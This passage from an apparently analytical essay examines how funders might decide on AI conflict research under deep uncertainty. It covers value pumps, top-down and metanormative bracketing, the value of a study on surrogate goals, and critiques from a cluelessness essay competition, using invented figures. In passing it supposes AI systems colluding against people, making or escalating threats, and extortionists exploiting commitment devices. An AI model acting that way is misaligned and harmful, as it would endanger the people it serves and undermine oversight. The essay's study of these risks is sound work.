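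Arif Ahmed's less rigid proposal is that people first identify the final results they would accept, then never take a step that rules out all of them. This also avoids the trap, although Gustafsson discusses a case where it arguably falls short.

### Waiting past a bonus

Another pump requires no cycle and targets anyone who finds some options impossible to compare. For example, a partner might offer to add a sure benefit of 1 to the crude research grant if the funder signs this month. The funder could instead wait until next month, then either sign without the bonus or decline.

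| Plan | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Sign now | −9 to 21 |
| Wait, then sign | −10 to 20 |
| Wait, then decline | 0 |

The funder may turn down the grant with the bonus, since it is neither better nor worse than doing nothing. Next month, the funder may sign the plain grant for the same reason. Each step seems permissible, but together they lose a benefit of 1. Gustafsson's version of this problem is called the single-souring value pump because it needs only one slightly worse copy of an option.

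Kollin and colleagues answer it with "wise choice", which the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz developed. A plan is wise if it never gives the person a reason to abandon it along the way and its result is not worse than that of any other plan that meets this first condition. Waiting and then signing is worse than signing now on every distribution, so it fails. The other two plans pass. A funder who waits should therefore decline next month. Declining is not worse than signing, so the funder never has to choose a worse option.

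The reply gives up some separability. Suppose a second funder first hears of the grant next month. This funder is permitted to sign, while the one who turned down the bonus is not, even though they face the same options with the same consequences. Kollin and colleagues consider this a minor violation, and it does seem minor for one person who plans ahead. It is harder to accept in an organisation where new staff might not know what their predecessors turned down. They would have to search old correspondence to find out whether they are permitted to make a grant, although nothing in that correspondence changes what the grant would do.

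The argument also assumes that the funder learns nothing during the month. If new evidence makes success more likely, waiting and then signing could be sensible.

### Bracketing whole plans

Kollin and colleagues extend top-down bracketing to sequences of choices with a two-step rule. The chooser first compares total consequences and removes every plan that includes a choice worse than the one another acceptable plan would make at that point. The chooser then uses top-down bracketing to compare the final results of the remaining plans, and picks one that no other plan covers.

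The table applies this to the offers from Monday to Wednesday.

| Plan | Final method | Comparison of totals | Bracketing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap on Monday | A− | Removed, because C is better by 6.2 to 8.2 | |
| Swap on Tuesday | B | Remains | Chosen |
| Swap on Wednesday | C | Remains | Ranks below B |
| Never swap | A | Removed, because C is better by 6 to 8 | |

The remaining plan is to decline A− on Monday and take B on Tuesday. More generally, no value pump can work against this rule, because the first step rules out any plan that ends in a certain loss. The same method would protect bottom-up bracketing from value pumps.

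The funder still has to act against one of the original rankings. Top-down bracketing ranks A− above B in a direct comparison, but under the plan the funder rejects A− and ends up with B. Kollin and colleagues accept this because comparisons of total consequences take precedence.

The offer of C also changes the funder's choice from A to B, even though the funder never accepts C. If nobody were going to offer C on Wednesday, the first step would not remove A, and the funder would keep A, which is better than B for the users. A funder who uses the rule therefore has to forecast later opportunities before making the first decision, and a mistaken forecast about an unwanted option could lead to the wrong grant.

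Clifton has said that neither he nor his co-authors have a satisfactory account of sequential choice yet. The main gap concerns information.

### A study of whether surrogate goals backfire

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good argued that anyone who maximizes expected value should accept free, relevant information, because it can't make their prospects worse if they are certain they will revise their beliefs correctly. Bracketing offers no such guarantee, and Kollin and colleagues admit that their rule may not recommend gathering evidence even when this seems clearly required. The rule uses the chooser's present beliefs to determine which effects to set aside, even though new evidence might bring some of those effects back into the decision.

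The crude research grant, worth 100 if it succeeds and −100 if it backfires, shows how this can happen. Before deciding, the funder could pay for a small study of whether surrogate goals backfire. In this invented example, the study is right 80% of the time, whether or not surrogate goals backfire.

| | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success before the study | 45% | 60% |
| Chance of success after a good result | 77% | 86% |
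| Chance of success after a bad result | 17% | 27% |
| Value of the grant before the study | −10 | 20 |
| Value of the grant after a good result | 53 | 71 |
| Value of the grant after a bad result | −66 | −45 |

Before the study, the funder can't tell whether the grant is better than doing nothing, but either result would settle the question. If p is the initial chance of success, running the study and making the grant only after a good result is worth 0.8 × 100p − 0.2 × 100(1 − p), which is between 25 and 40. This plan is better than doing nothing on every distribution, and better than making the grant immediately by 20 to 35. If the study used money that would otherwise have given today's users a benefit of 3, the plan would still be better than doing nothing by 22 to 37, and the funder would not need bracketing.

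But the study could have side effects. It might show extortionists how to get around surrogate goals, or alert developers to a danger they had missed. Suppose these effects could change the value of the far future by anything from −50 to 50, independently of everything else. The plan would then change the value of the far future by between −25 and 90. Including the users' loss of 3, the total is between −28 and 87.

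Under top-down bracketing, the far future now drops out, leaving only the users, whose loss of 3 counts against the study. The funder knows that the study would settle whether to make the research grant, whatever the result, but this doesn't affect the decision. The side effects are a good reason to hesitate, but it is much less clear why they should make the decision depend only on a benefit of 3 for today's users. If the worst side effect were a loss of less than 22, the total would stay positive and the rule would favour the study.

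### Who bears the risk and who gains from the information

One commenter on Clifton's summary of the paper argued that people who maximize expected value are willing to guess about important long-run effects and learn from their mistakes, while people who use bracketing may never learn about anything they set aside. In the commenter's view, people who use bracketing would then move into safer, less important work and lose influence to those who guessed.

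A reply in the same discussion divided the cases by who is affected. In some, the people who would gain from the information are not the ones exposed to the project's uncertain direct effects. Suppose volunteers let experimental agents handle their disputes for a year, which could change the volunteers' welfare by between −2 and 2. The findings would improve the agents that other people use later, raising those people's welfare by between 1 and 4. Bracketing sets aside the effect on the volunteers, because it could be good or bad, and counts the gain to the later users, so it favours the trial over doing nothing.

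If the volunteers are also the only later users, the effects on them have to be added. The total is between −1 and 6, so the volunteers drop out as well, and no ranking remains. The information would have to be worth more than 2 on every distribution to outweigh the worst direct harm. According to the reply, recommendations will probably be intermediate when the two groups partly overlap.

The surrogate goals study belongs with the less favourable case, because the far future is exposed to its side effects and also gains from its findings. Using finer locations of value might separate the side effects from the benefits. For example, if the volunteers' trial year and their later lives count as different locations, we can set aside the trial year and still count the later benefit. This is hard to do for the surrogate goals study because nobody knows when or where in the far future its side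 effects would occur.

Clifton suggests that a better rule might let the set of effects that count change as beliefs change. Kollin and colleagues point out that any such rule would still avoid value pumps if it kept the requirements of wise choice. Nobody has worked out when a rule should let someone act on evidence they expect to get but do not yet have.

### How reliable the study would have to be

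Assuming that the study is right 80% of the time is optimistic. If it had no side effects but was right only half the time, the funder would learn nothing from it, and making the grant after a good result would be worth −5 at the pessimistic end of the range. The plan is better than doing nothing on every distribution only if the study is right more than 55% of the time. If any reliability from 50% to 80% is defensible, the plan is worth between −5 and 40, and the comparison is indeterminate again.

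There is no track record of studies predicting the far-future effects of AI research, so the funder can't check whether a study is above or below 55%. However, researchers can test specific ways that surrogate goals might fail. For example, a follow-up to the experiment with language-model agents could add an agent that makes the threats and record whether it switches to the harmless target or keeps making ordinary threats. If it kept making ordinary threats, that would be strong evidence of an implementation failure, at least in similar agents.

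The funder would learn less from a good result, because it would not show whether later systems would behave in the same way, or whether the world would be better if they did. The study may therefore be more reliable for finding bad projects than for confirming good ones, which can still be useful. For example, a bad result might lower the chance of success to between 20% and 40%, while a good result would leave it indeterminate. The funder would then know to reject the grant after a bad result, but neither result would clearly favor making it.

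### Saving the money

If no grant is clearly better than doing nothing, the funder could keep the money for now. One argument for waiting is that the funder can still make the same grant later, and may know more by then.

Whether waiting is better than making the research grant now depends on the chance that new evidence arrives in time. Suppose the evidence would be free and as reliable as the original study, and that the funder will make no grant unless it arrives while the grant can still make a difference. Granting now is worth −10 at the pessimistic end and 20 at the optimistic end. If the chance is 60%, waiting is worth 0.6 × 25 = 15 at the pessimistic end and 0.6 × 40 = 24 at the optimistic end, so it is better on every distribution. If the chance is 40%, waiting is worth 10 and 16, which is still better at the pessimistic end but worse at the optimistic end. The two options are equal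 at the optimistic end when the chance is 50%.

Some AI conflict work, such as training against spite, has to happen early, so waiting may mean missing the chance to do it. Work on a problem that will remain open for years, such as how to verify what another system has built, is easier to postpone.

Bracketing can also favour saving simply because the money would do more good later. Suppose spending now would benefit this year's users by 3, while saving would let the funder benefit next year's users by 3.3. Bracketing sets aside effects on the far future but counts both groups of users, so it favours saving by 0.3. If next year's benefit could be anything from 2 to 5, the two groups would form conflicting maximal bracket-sets, and the rule would not rank the options.

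### Building capacity

Funders can also try to put their successors in a better position to act. DiGiovanni divides this work into high-footprint and low-footprint capacity-building, according to how much it changes the world in the meantime.

High-footprint work includes building a movement, promoting broad values, gaining influence over AI development or policy, and trying to make civilization wiser. Its supporters expect the future to go better by their values if more of the people with power share those values. This seems to hold across many possible futures, so their argument may not require a detailed forecast.

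DiGiovanni objects that "power" covers too many different things, including access to advanced AI, influence over governments and armies, the ability to spread ideas, bargaining leverage and the means to make values permanent. Gaining more of one could mean losing some of another. His example is helping the United States win an AI race, which might strengthen liberal democratic values but also make misaligned AI more likely. The same worry applies to AI conflict. If a funder helps careful developers gain bargaining leverage, their rivals might respond with threats or rush to catch up.

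Low-footprint work includes saving money, selectively contacting influential people with very similar priorities, and doing research but sharing it selectively. The argument for it is that a future self with more money and knowledge will make better choices, while little else changes. DiGiovanni agrees that this could happen but denies that the benefit clearly outweighs the possible harms. Other donors might copy a funder who saves and miss an urgent project that would have done a great deal of good. Research changes which ideas come to mind later, and could lead the funder to try a worse project than they otherwise would have.

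The future self's approval of these choices does not help, because the funder has to decide now, using present beliefs, and the future self's plans might look bad by those beliefs. DiGiovanni admits that his examples can sound like nitpicking. He thinks this is because people give too much weight to the effects they intend and imagine their future selves as more consistent than they will be.

DiGiovanni's objections are stronger against some versions of low-footprint work than others. In the savings example with a 60% chance of timely evidence, waiting was at least 15 units better than doing nothing. To reverse that result, the side effects of waiting would have to do about a seventh as much harm as a successful grant would do good. Side effects that large seem unlikely for a small donor who tells nobody about the decision, but less unlikely for a large foundation that others follow. DiGiovanni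 could reply that the side effects also reach the far future, so nobody has grounds for calling them small. Less reliable evidence would help his case, because waiting would be less valuable and smaller side effects could reverse the result.

DiGiovanni argues against relying on successors to repair the damage if an intervention backfires, because some harm may be irreversible by the time anyone knows how to fix it, and the wrong people may end up with the power to try. For example, a movement that draws rivals into building dangerous AI can't count on its successors being in charge of the result.

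Some participants, including Magnus Vinding, still think research and flexible resources are good choices under cluelessness. Vinding's essay *Defusing Cluelessness with Degrees of Justification*, which appeared in the EA Forum's *Cluelessness Critiques Week* (2026), proposes comparing options by degree, so that a comparison isn't indeterminate just because one distribution ranks the options differently. Clifton, one of the judges, found the idea interesting but doubted that anyone's range of distributions has clear enough edges to determine even a degree of preference.

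### What AI conflict research gains

The information argument supports AI conflict research only where the findings would change a decision. A private test of whether surrogate goals make ordinary threats more damaging could qualify, because a bad result would be a reason to stop. The test would cost much less than a large programme, and the funder could delay publication until someone had checked whether the findings would help extortionists. It is worth running before the larger programme if its worst side effects are smaller than the value of avoiding a bad grant.

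The research grant as a whole gets much less support. Paying two researchers to develop and publish methods can inform a later choice, but other people can also use the methods as soon as they appear. The grant also trains specialists and draws attention to the subject, so part of it is high-footprint capacity-building, and DiGiovanni's objections to that kind of work apply even though the grant is for research.

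If a funder who uses top-down bracketing sets aside far-future effects, even the private test may lose its long-run justification. The remaining reason to run it is what developers can learn about the agents people use today. For example, if they find that an agent escalates when it meets an unfamiliar threat, they can correct it before the next release, and the funder can still count the benefit to users.

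## Choosing without comparing total consequences

If a funder finds the comparison of total consequences indeterminate and also doubts every way of dividing the world into locations, bracketing gives either no ranking or one based on a grouping the funder can't defend. Several proposals offer another basis for choosing, and most of them deny a premise of DiGiovanni's argument.

### The premise in dispute

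Under what DiGiovanni calls the normative premise, a person can prefer one act to another on impartial altruistic grounds only if they expect its total consequences to be better. More exactly, they must expect that an idealized version of themselves, able to weigh every possible consequence, would give that act the higher expected value. They can form this expectation through rough, informal weighing, without knowing what the idealized self would conclude.

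In September 2026, after a competition for critiques of his argument, DiGiovanni added that he accepts there may be impartial reasons for particular acts, but denies that the balance of reasons favours any act over another. For example, surrogate goals could make threats harmless, which is a reason for the research grant, but the funder also has reasons against it. He defends the premise by arguing that a preference without a favourable balance of reasons is arbitrary, because the funder would have just as much justification for the opposite preference.

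### Four challenges from the competition

The philosopher Nicholaos Jones objects that the premise assumes a contestable idea of impartiality. DiGiovanni takes an impartial comparison to cover all possible consequences, but other accounts don't require this. The American Bar Association's code for judges requires competence, diligence and freedom from bias. Richard Bradley's proposed condition requires only that a verdict stay the same when the people affected trade places. A funder could meet either standard while considering a limited set of consequences.

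A commenter replied that many altruists care about the overall effects of their actions and would need an argument for ignoring some of them. Jones answered that they may have to change their aim, just as physicists after Einstein gave up absolute motion but kept objective facts about motion. Jones may be right, but a funder can't determine from either standard which consequences to include. One careful, unbiased assessor might consider only the users of today's negotiating agents and approve the testing grant, while another might include the two trading populations and reject it.

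The philosopher Marc Moffett starts with a funder who knows that two grants would do exactly the same amount of good and tosses a coin to choose between them. The choice is arbitrary, but the funder's purpose is still entirely altruistic. Moffett argues that the coin is acceptable because the funder has used all the guidance available, and that a clueless funder who has checked everything within reach may toss a coin for the same reason. This reasoning doesn't cover a funder who tosses the coin without checking first.

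The argument shows that a clueless funder can choose without doing anything wrong, but not that the funder has a reason to prefer the option the coin picks, because the coin could just as easily have landed the other way. Moffett's standard rules out some choices, since it requires people to act on near-term effects when these are within reach and decisive. This makes it similar to bracketing, and it needs its own account of which effects are within reach.

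Ville Kokko's *The Cluelessness Horizon Argument* (2026) argues that people are clearly clueless about consequences beyond a certain horizon, so they should base their decisions on the consequences within it. DiGiovanni replies that cluelessness comes mostly from having conflicting information about effects, and much less from having none. In the research grant example, the funder has specific reasons on both sides, and a horizon that excluded only complete unknowns would not remove any of them.

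In the essay that won the competition, Elliott Thornley argues against both the premise and the conclusion. Suppose the funder doesn't know whether research on surrogate goals does more good when the results are public or when only a few developers see them.

| Option | First distribution | Second distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Public research | 12 | −10 |
| Private research | −10 | 12 |
| Doing nothing | 0 | 0 |
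| Coin toss between public and private | 1 | 1 |

The normative premise gives the funder no reason to prefer either kind of research to doing nothing, even though doing nothing is best on neither distribution. Thornley finds this implausible, and Mogensen similarly counted it as a drawback of maximality. Thornley also points out that the coin toss is better than doing nothing on both distributions. More generally, under standard assumptions, if an act is best on no distribution in the set, some random mixture of acts is better than it on every distribution. If so, at least one impartial preference is justified, and DiGiovanni's conclusion is false as stated.

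Thornley suggests excluding acts that aren't best on any distribution and choosing one that is uniquely best on at least one distribution. To find such an act, the funder could ask which option is best at the probability they would name if forced to pick one. At 52%, the crude research grant is worth 4, so it is better than doing nothing.

In comments published by Aldred and Tremlett, one judge called the argument neat but considered this a very thin form of support. The same grant is worth −10 at 45%, so a funder who chooses it because of the 52% figure ignores other distributions that seem equally defensible. The judge also doubted that people can identify the two kinds of act in practice, or that anyone who uses ranges has to prefer a random mixture.

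Thornley proposed testing the first kind by comparing an act with close variants on either side. Suppose a grant could be $40,000, $50,000 or $60,000, and every dollar has the same unknown effect. The largest grant is best if the effect is good, and the smallest is best if it is bad. The middle grant is never the sole best option, but that isn't enough to exclude it. Tossing a coin between the other two has the same expected value as the middle grant on every distribution, so no mixture beats it. In the discussion, Thornley accepted that the test doesn't rule such acts out.

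The coin toss works in the table because whatever makes public research harmful makes private research helpful. This may not be true of AI conflict. If both kinds of research could help AI systems collude against people, both would do more harm than good on some distribution. Doing nothing would be best on that distribution, so the funder could no longer rule it out.

### Rules of thumb

One entrant argued that people don't need to anticipate the verdict of an idealized self, just as a weak chess player can have a good reason to protect the king without knowing what a grandmaster would play. David Thorstad and Andreas Mogensen had already made a fuller case in 2020 for heuristics, simple procedures that leave out much of the available information. They argue that a clueless person can be rational in following a procedure that simplifies or ignores possible long-run effects, because a good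 procedure can produce sensible decisions with reasonable effort.

DiGiovanni objects that the funder still needs a reason to think a heuristic favours acts with better total consequences. Chess players have such a reason because they can count how often people who protect their kings win, but nobody can make a similar count for effects over the whole future. If the funder follows the heuristic for some other reason, such as saving time, they have a reason to choose the grant but have not judged impartially that it is better.

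"Follow cooperative norms" is the heuristic most obviously relevant to AI conflict. Such norms include keeping agreements, not making threats and dividing disputed resources evenly. People have tried these norms in many kinds of dispute, and following them makes behaviour easier to predict, which helps with the problem of private information. A funder could apply them to its own conduct by warning developers about a weakness before publishing it, or by refusing to fund work that breaks a research agreement. These choices require few resources and no forecast of the far future.

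Training AI systems to follow the same norms, however, is itself an intervention that could backfire. In the earlier bargaining model, war destroyed a fifth of the pot, so a side that puts its chance of winning at p expects to get 0.8p of the pot from fighting. It will accept half of the pot only if p is below 62.5%. Two sides that each put their chances at 60% would therefore both accept an even split.

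But suppose both sides agree that one of them has an 80% chance of winning. War is worth 0.64 to the stronger side and 0.16 to the weaker, so both would prefer a 70–30 split to fighting. A weaker side trained to insist on half would reject that split, and the norm would cause a war that ordinary bargaining could have prevented. The record of human norms doesn't show how often this would happen between AI systems, whose relative strength may change much faster. The heuristic is therefore a better guide to how a funder should behave than to what it should teach AI systems.

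### Aiming at events with lasting effects

Another response to cluelessness is to look for moments when the world could settle into a lasting state. Greaves and MacAskill argue that the effects of most acts are hard to predict far ahead, but that a few events, such as extinction or the start of a permanent world government, could determine the course of the future. Someone who makes a good lasting state more likely doesn't need to predict every intermediate effect.

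Christian Tarsney has modelled the value of making a lasting improvement to the world. In his model, an act moves the world into a better state than it would otherwise be in, and the difference lasts until an outside event erases it. If the chance of such an event is r per year, the difference lasts 1/r years on average. Suppose AI conflict work makes a stable, peaceful order one percentage point more likely, and that order is better than the alternative by 1 unit per year. If r is 1%, the work is worth 0.01 × 100 = 1 unit. If r is 0.01%, it is worth 0.01 × 10,000 = 100 units.

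The philosopher Simon Friederich replies that attempts to influence such events may backfire. Long duration doesn't remove this risk, because it multiplies losses as well as gains. If the work could change the probability of the peaceful order by anything from −0.5 to +1 percentage points, its value ranges from −0.5 to 1 in the first case and from −50 to 100 in the second. DiGiovanni's ranges for AI control also concerned lasting futures and were indeterminate for the same reason.

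Lasting effects can make a decision harder. Suppose the work also has a sure benefit of 3 for people alive today. With the shorter duration, its total value is between 2.5 and 4, so it is better than doing nothing. With the longer duration, the total is between −47 and 103, so the comparison is indeterminate. For a funder of international agreements, this is an argument for expiry dates and review clauses, but only if the agreement does enough good before it lapses and the unlisted effects are also short-lived.

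Moffett offers a different reason to expect good effects to last. Some acts are structured in a way that helps them keep producing value. People who learn to read can learn more, use their other resources better and correct their own mistakes. Those who use such skills later also have selfish reasons to avoid the worst outcomes, so they resist harmful effects more than beneficial ones. Moffett thinks this can justify believing that an act with better near-term effects is better overall, at least for some kinds of education.

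A commenter replied that education may help people racing to build powerful AI as much as it helps those trying to make it safe. Another problem for AI conflict work is that Moffett's appeal to self-interest is weakest when errors harm outsiders. In the earlier river dispute, the two states have strong reason to fix errors that hurt them both, but much less reason to fix one that hurts the country downstream. The argument is therefore most plausible for training that helps the parties avoid misunderstandings.

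### Starting from reasons

James Aitchison's *Start with Reasons, Not Global Welfare* (2026) reverses the order of DiGiovanni's premise. Aitchison argues that people should first identify the reasons that the evidence supports, then consider opposing uncertain effects, and reach an overall judgment only if they can weigh the two. He accepts that total welfare may summarize a successful deliberation but denies that it is the source of every impartial reason. Even an evaluator who knew everything about human happiness, fish pain and insect experience might find no common scale for adding them.

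The essay's example is a £1,000 donation to an effective malaria charity. The cost to the donor is a modest reason against giving, and the benefit to a child is a strong reason for it. The effects on later generations are unclear. The child may also eat many animals over a lifetime, which could be a very large reason against the donation, but nobody knows how large. Aitchison accepts that the donor may remain clueless about whether the reasons favour donating overall. But the donor can still see the reason to help the child, and the mere possibility of unknown harms doesn't create an equal reason against donating.

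One commenter raised the same grouping problem that bracketing faces. A donor could just as well start with the suffering of the animals that the saved children will eat, and leave the benefit to the children among the remaining, uncertain effects. A second commenter asked how to decide when the reasons can't be weighed, and whether the harm to animals counts as a mere possibility or as something more.

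Both objections apply to AI conflict work. The evidence for the research grant includes an experiment in which language models learned to treat surrogate threats like ordinary ones. No experiment has tested whether commitment devices would help extortionists, but the mechanism by which they could is easy to understand. A funder who counts only tested effects will favour the grant partly because nobody has tested the harm. If the funder also counts well-understood mechanisms, there are reasons on both sides and no method for weighing them. Aitchison's approach would not settle whether to make the grant, but it would improve the memo explaining it by separating what the funder knows from what the funder suspects.

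### Spreading the money

The funder could also divide the budget among several projects, so that one mistake doesn't spoil everything. The entrant who used the chess example recommends this, and a reader asked how it follows from cluelessness. Spreading money makes the result less variable, but someone who cares about total welfare has no direct reason to want that. Suppose two projects could each be worth anything from −10 to 20, independently of each other. If their effects are proportional to the money they receive, splitting the budget equally between them can still be worth anything from −10 to 20.

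Spreading helps when one project does well on exactly the distributions where the other does badly, as in Thornley's example. If the funder could split the money equally between public and private research, the combination would be worth 1 on both distributions. But splitting the money wouldn't preserve secrecy, because extortionists could read the public half's published results whatever the other half kept private. Tossing a coin to choose one project avoids this problem, although most grantmakers would be reluctant to justify that method to their board.

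A funder who is unsure about morality could instead divide the budget among moral views in proportion to their plausibility. This is reasonable when the views recommend different causes. It works less well when a view can't rank any of the causes, because the funder then has no basis for deciding how to spend that view's share. It also can't accommodate prohibitions. If building tools for extortion is wrong, withholding 40% of the budget from it isn't enough, because the rest could still fund it.

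### Letting other moral views decide

Toby Crisford's *A case for ignoring unawareness* (2026) describes a natural reaction to DiGiovanni's argument: if it leaves no reason to choose one act over another, people may as well assume it is wrong and carry on as before. Crisford grants that DiGiovanni's answer is convincing, since people also have other reasons, such as honesty and compassion. Those reasons may not support what the funder was already doing.

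DiGiovanni has developed this answer into a rule he calls **metanormative bracketing**, for people who give weight to several normative views. Each view combines a moral theory with standards for forming beliefs and making decisions. The person sets aside the views that can't rank two options and chooses using the rest. The rule works like top-down bracketing, with normative views in place of people or regions, so the funder chooses an option if every maximal group of views favours it.

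Suppose the funder gives 60% weight to impartial consequentialism and 40% to a duty not to build tools for extortion. The proposal is to publish research that includes a method for AI systems to bind themselves to carry out threats. The table compares publishing with doing nothing. Its numbers are invented, and it assumes that the two views' verdicts can be measured on the same scale.

| View | Weight | Verdict on publishing | Weighted verdict |
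|---|---|---|---|
| Impartial consequentialism | 60% | −10 to 20 | −6 to 12 |
| Duty not to build tools for extortion | 40% | −5 | −2 |
| Both together | 100% | | −8 to 10 |

The usual way to decide under moral uncertainty is to add up the moral views' weighted verdicts. Here the sum could be anywhere from −8 to 10, so one view's lack of a verdict leaves the whole decision without one. Under metanormative bracketing, the only group of views that favours an option is the duty by itself, so the funder should not publish.

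The rule matters most to people who take cluelessness seriously. If the funder gave consequentialism a weight of only 10%, the weighted value of publication would range from −1 to 2 under consequentialism and be −4.5 under the duty. The sum would always be negative, so the funder could reject publication without bracketing.

A third option is to pay for the same research but show it only to a few developers who work on defences. If the duty doesn't forbid this, private research and doing nothing both rank above publishing, but neither view ranks them against each other, so the funder may choose either. The rule excludes the most objectionable option but doesn't settle the main question of whether to fund the research privately or do nothing.

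The philosopher Lee Elkin proposes a simpler method, in which each option gets votes from the views that permit it. A view that permits everything would have no influence on the result. But voting ignores how wrong an option is on each view. If the funder gave 51% of the weight to a view on which publishing is slightly better and 49% to one on which it is a grave wrong, publishing would win. DiGiovanni's rule can avoid this because it adds up the strength of the verdicts within each group. When several options remain, he suggests scoring each one by how far it beats or loses to the others.

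### How to count views

A version of the locations problem also arises here, because the result can depend on what counts as one view. Suppose the funder's consequentialism also gives extra weight to today's users, who would gain from publication. After weighting, this extra concern for users contributes 3 in favour of publishing, and the impartial part still contributes between −6 and 12.

The same moral beliefs can lead the funder to either choice, depending on whether it treats the two parts as one view or two. If they are one view, that view's verdict ranges from −3 to 15, so the funder sets it aside and follows the duty, which counts against publication. If they are two views, the funder sets aside only the impartial part. The concern for users and the duty then add up to 3 − 2 = 1, so the funder should publish.

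Kuutti Lappalainen devised a similar case for DiGiovanni, in which an engineer must choose between leaking a design flaw to the press and reporting it internally. DiGiovanni concedes that there is no obviously correct way to divide views, though he thinks plainly immoral acts would lose under any division. Ameenah makes the objection in the title of an entry published on the EA Forum during the competition, and adds that a rule for dividing views would defeat DiGiovanni's argument for near-term work. A funder can at least describe its moral views before looking at the grants, and check whether splitting or merging those views changes the decision.

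### Whether a duty can avoid the same problem

A duty can settle the funder's choice only if the funder can apply it without predicting all the consequences. "Minimize extortion" fails this test, because research on surrogate goals might increase or reduce total extortion. "Don't supply a tool whose main use is to make threats credible" is easier to apply, because it depends on what the tool does. Under this narrower duty, the funder could publish the procedure for recognising surrogate threats but withhold the commitment device.

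Some concern for consequences will remain even without comparing totals. In the discussion of *Announcing Cluelessness Critiques Competition* (2026), an unnamed judge reportedly said that any plausible moral view must favour saving two drowning children over one, other things being equal. The judge wanted an account of how that limited consequentialism would work without reintroducing cluelessness. The narrow duty faces the same difficulty when every available option supplies some tool that could support threats, because the funder then has to ask which option would do the least harm.

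Mogensen and MacAskill raise a more general problem, the Paralysis Argument. Many people believe that causing harm is worse than failing to provide an equal benefit. But even trivial acts cause countless harms and benefits to strangers in later generations. If an act causes 1,000 units of each and the harms count double, its balance is −1,000. People who hold this view should then do as little as possible. Williamson (2022) answers this argument in a chapter of a doctoral thesis. The narrow duty avoids the problem only if the funder can explain why supplying a recognisable tool differs from causing harm through a long chain of accidents.

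### When a view claims higher stakes

DiGiovanni thinks metanormative bracketing probably favours near-term work. Bracketing by location ranks the testing grant by its assessable effects. Even a funder who gives this view little weight, because of doubts about locations, may end up relying on it after setting aside the views that give no verdict. It wouldn't necessarily favour the testing grant, because the losses of the two trading populations also count.

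But some people also give weight to a view with precise probabilities. Suppose the funder gives this view a weight of 1%, and on this view the published research is worth 100,000. The research then contributes 1,000 after weighting, which far outweighs the duty's −2. The funder would publish, just as they would if they rejected the case for cluelessness.

DiGiovanni replies that two such numbers can both measure welfare without sharing a scale. The figure of 100,000 depends on probabilities that he considers arbitrary, so he thinks it gives a weaker reason than its size suggests. This reply is consistent with his other arguments, but it makes a rule that responds to stakes much less appealing, because the funder now has to judge how much each view's numbers should count. DiGiovanni admits that favouring the long-term view would not be obviously unreasonable.

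He also suggests that the answer could depend on how much one gives up by acting. Devoting a career to long-term work means giving up a lot of near-term good, whereas advising a friend on an AI company's safety team means giving up very little. A funder might therefore spend its main budget on effects it can assess, and still give a developer its best long-run advice about a commitment device when asked.

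## What the rules recommend for AI conflict work

The table applies the rules to the four kinds of AI conflict work: research on surrogate goals, training against spite, tests of today's negotiating agents, and agreements between states or developers. It compares each with doing nothing. Only the maximality column is based on a published conclusion. DiGiovanni concludes that nobody can justify preferring any act to any other on impartial altruistic grounds, which covers all four projects, although he didn't examine them individually. The other columns are inferences from the rules and the earlier invented numbers.

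| Work | Precise expected value (inferred) | Maximality with UEV (published) | Top-down bracketing (inferred) | Metanormative bracketing (inferred) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research on surrogate goals | Fund at a 52% chance of success, decline at 49% | Fund or decline | Level with doing nothing if only the far future is at stake | Fund private research or decline, but don't publish tools for extortion |
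| Training against spite | Fund if the best guess is that agents can still deter threats and compete | Fund or decline | Fund if it clearly helps today's users, otherwise level with doing nothing | Same as top-down bracketing |
| Tests of today's agents | Fund if the best guess is that the far future gains more than 1 | Fund or decline | Decline if the trading populations lose 4, fund if they are sure to lose less than 3 | Same as top-down bracketing |
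| Agreements and incident channels | Fund if the best guess is that less war outweighs the effects on who holds power | Fund or decline | Fund a channel if it clearly lowers the risk to people alive today, decline limits on AI if developers' losses are the only clear effect | Same as top-down bracketing |

The last column assumes that the funder gives weight to impartial consequentialism, bracketing by location and a duty not to build tools for extortion. Impartial consequentialism gives no ranking here, so the verdicts depend on the other two views. A funder who also gave a little weight to a view that uses precise probabilities about the far future could reach different verdicts, because the stakes are much higher under that view.

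With a precise expected value, the funder nearly always gets an answer, but that answer may have little to do with today's users. In the testing grant example, the users and the two trading populations together lose 1, while the far future could gain or lose up to 1,000. The grant is worth 9 if the funder's best guess for the far future is a gain of 10, and −11 if it is a loss of 10. These guesses differ by only 1% of the defensible range but lead to opposite decisions.

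What top-down bracketing recommends can depend on a minor effect, as with an agreement to limit AI development. AI companies would almost certainly lose money. Other people alive today might wait longer for new medicines or might avoid a disaster, so the overall effect on them may be indeterminate, like the effect on the far future. The companies' loss would then be the only clear effect, and it would count against the agreement. The proposal by Scher and colleagues preserves access to current, safe applications, which would reduce the loss but probably not eliminate it.

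Which column a funder should follow depends on where they disagree with DiGiovanni's argument. In his June 2026 summary, he writes that people who think an act is justified if it looks good after bracketing should arguably prioritize near-term causes. People who think they should form a best guess about total consequences should look for projects that still look good after accounting for as many strange considerations as possible, rather than ignoring them. For the research grant, these would include the chance that peaceful AI systems collude, or that aliens would otherwise have settled the same part of space. DiGiovanni notes that several writers believe mainstream work on existential risk meets this standard, but he wants them to make the case much more carefully. People who think cautious steps such as saving money avoid the problem should take those steps instead of funding popular projects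 whose justification depends on arbitrary guesses.

### Why long-range research ties with doing nothing

Suppose the research grant affects only future AI systems and the people who live alongside them, and the funder can't tell for any group of those people whether the effect is good or bad. A near-term project gives today's users a sure benefit of 3, and its far-future effects are just as hard to assess. The two projects' far-future effects are independent.

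| Comparison | Today's users | Far future | Everyone | Top-down bracketing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research grant minus doing nothing | 0 | −1,000 to 1,000 | −1,000 to 1,000 | Equal |
| Near-term project minus doing nothing | 3 | −1,000 to 1,000 | −997 to 1,003 | Near-term project |
| Near-term project minus research grant | 3 | −2,000 to 2,000 | −1,997 to 2,003 | Near-term project |

The research grant doesn't affect today's users, so the comparison between the grant and doing nothing is determinate for them. Adding anyone from the far future would make the comparison indeterminate, so today's users form the only maximal bracket-set. Because the two options are equally good for that set, bracketing ranks them equally.

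The near-term project ranks above both because it is better for the users, however large the far-future stakes are. If the research grant could change the far future by a million in either direction, and the near-term project helped one user by 0.01, the near-term project would still rank higher.

The tie requires at least one location that the grant certainly leaves unchanged, because Kollin and colleagues leave two options unranked if there is no maximal bracket-set. Even a small grant changes who meets whom this year, so perhaps nobody is completely unaffected. A funder could reply that these accidental effects are cases of simple cluelessness, which cancel out in expectation. If the locations are regions of space and time, including last year guarantees a tie, because no grant can change it. It would be odd if including last year made an important difference, and it makes none when these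 are the only two options, because the funder may pick either one whether they are equal or unranked.

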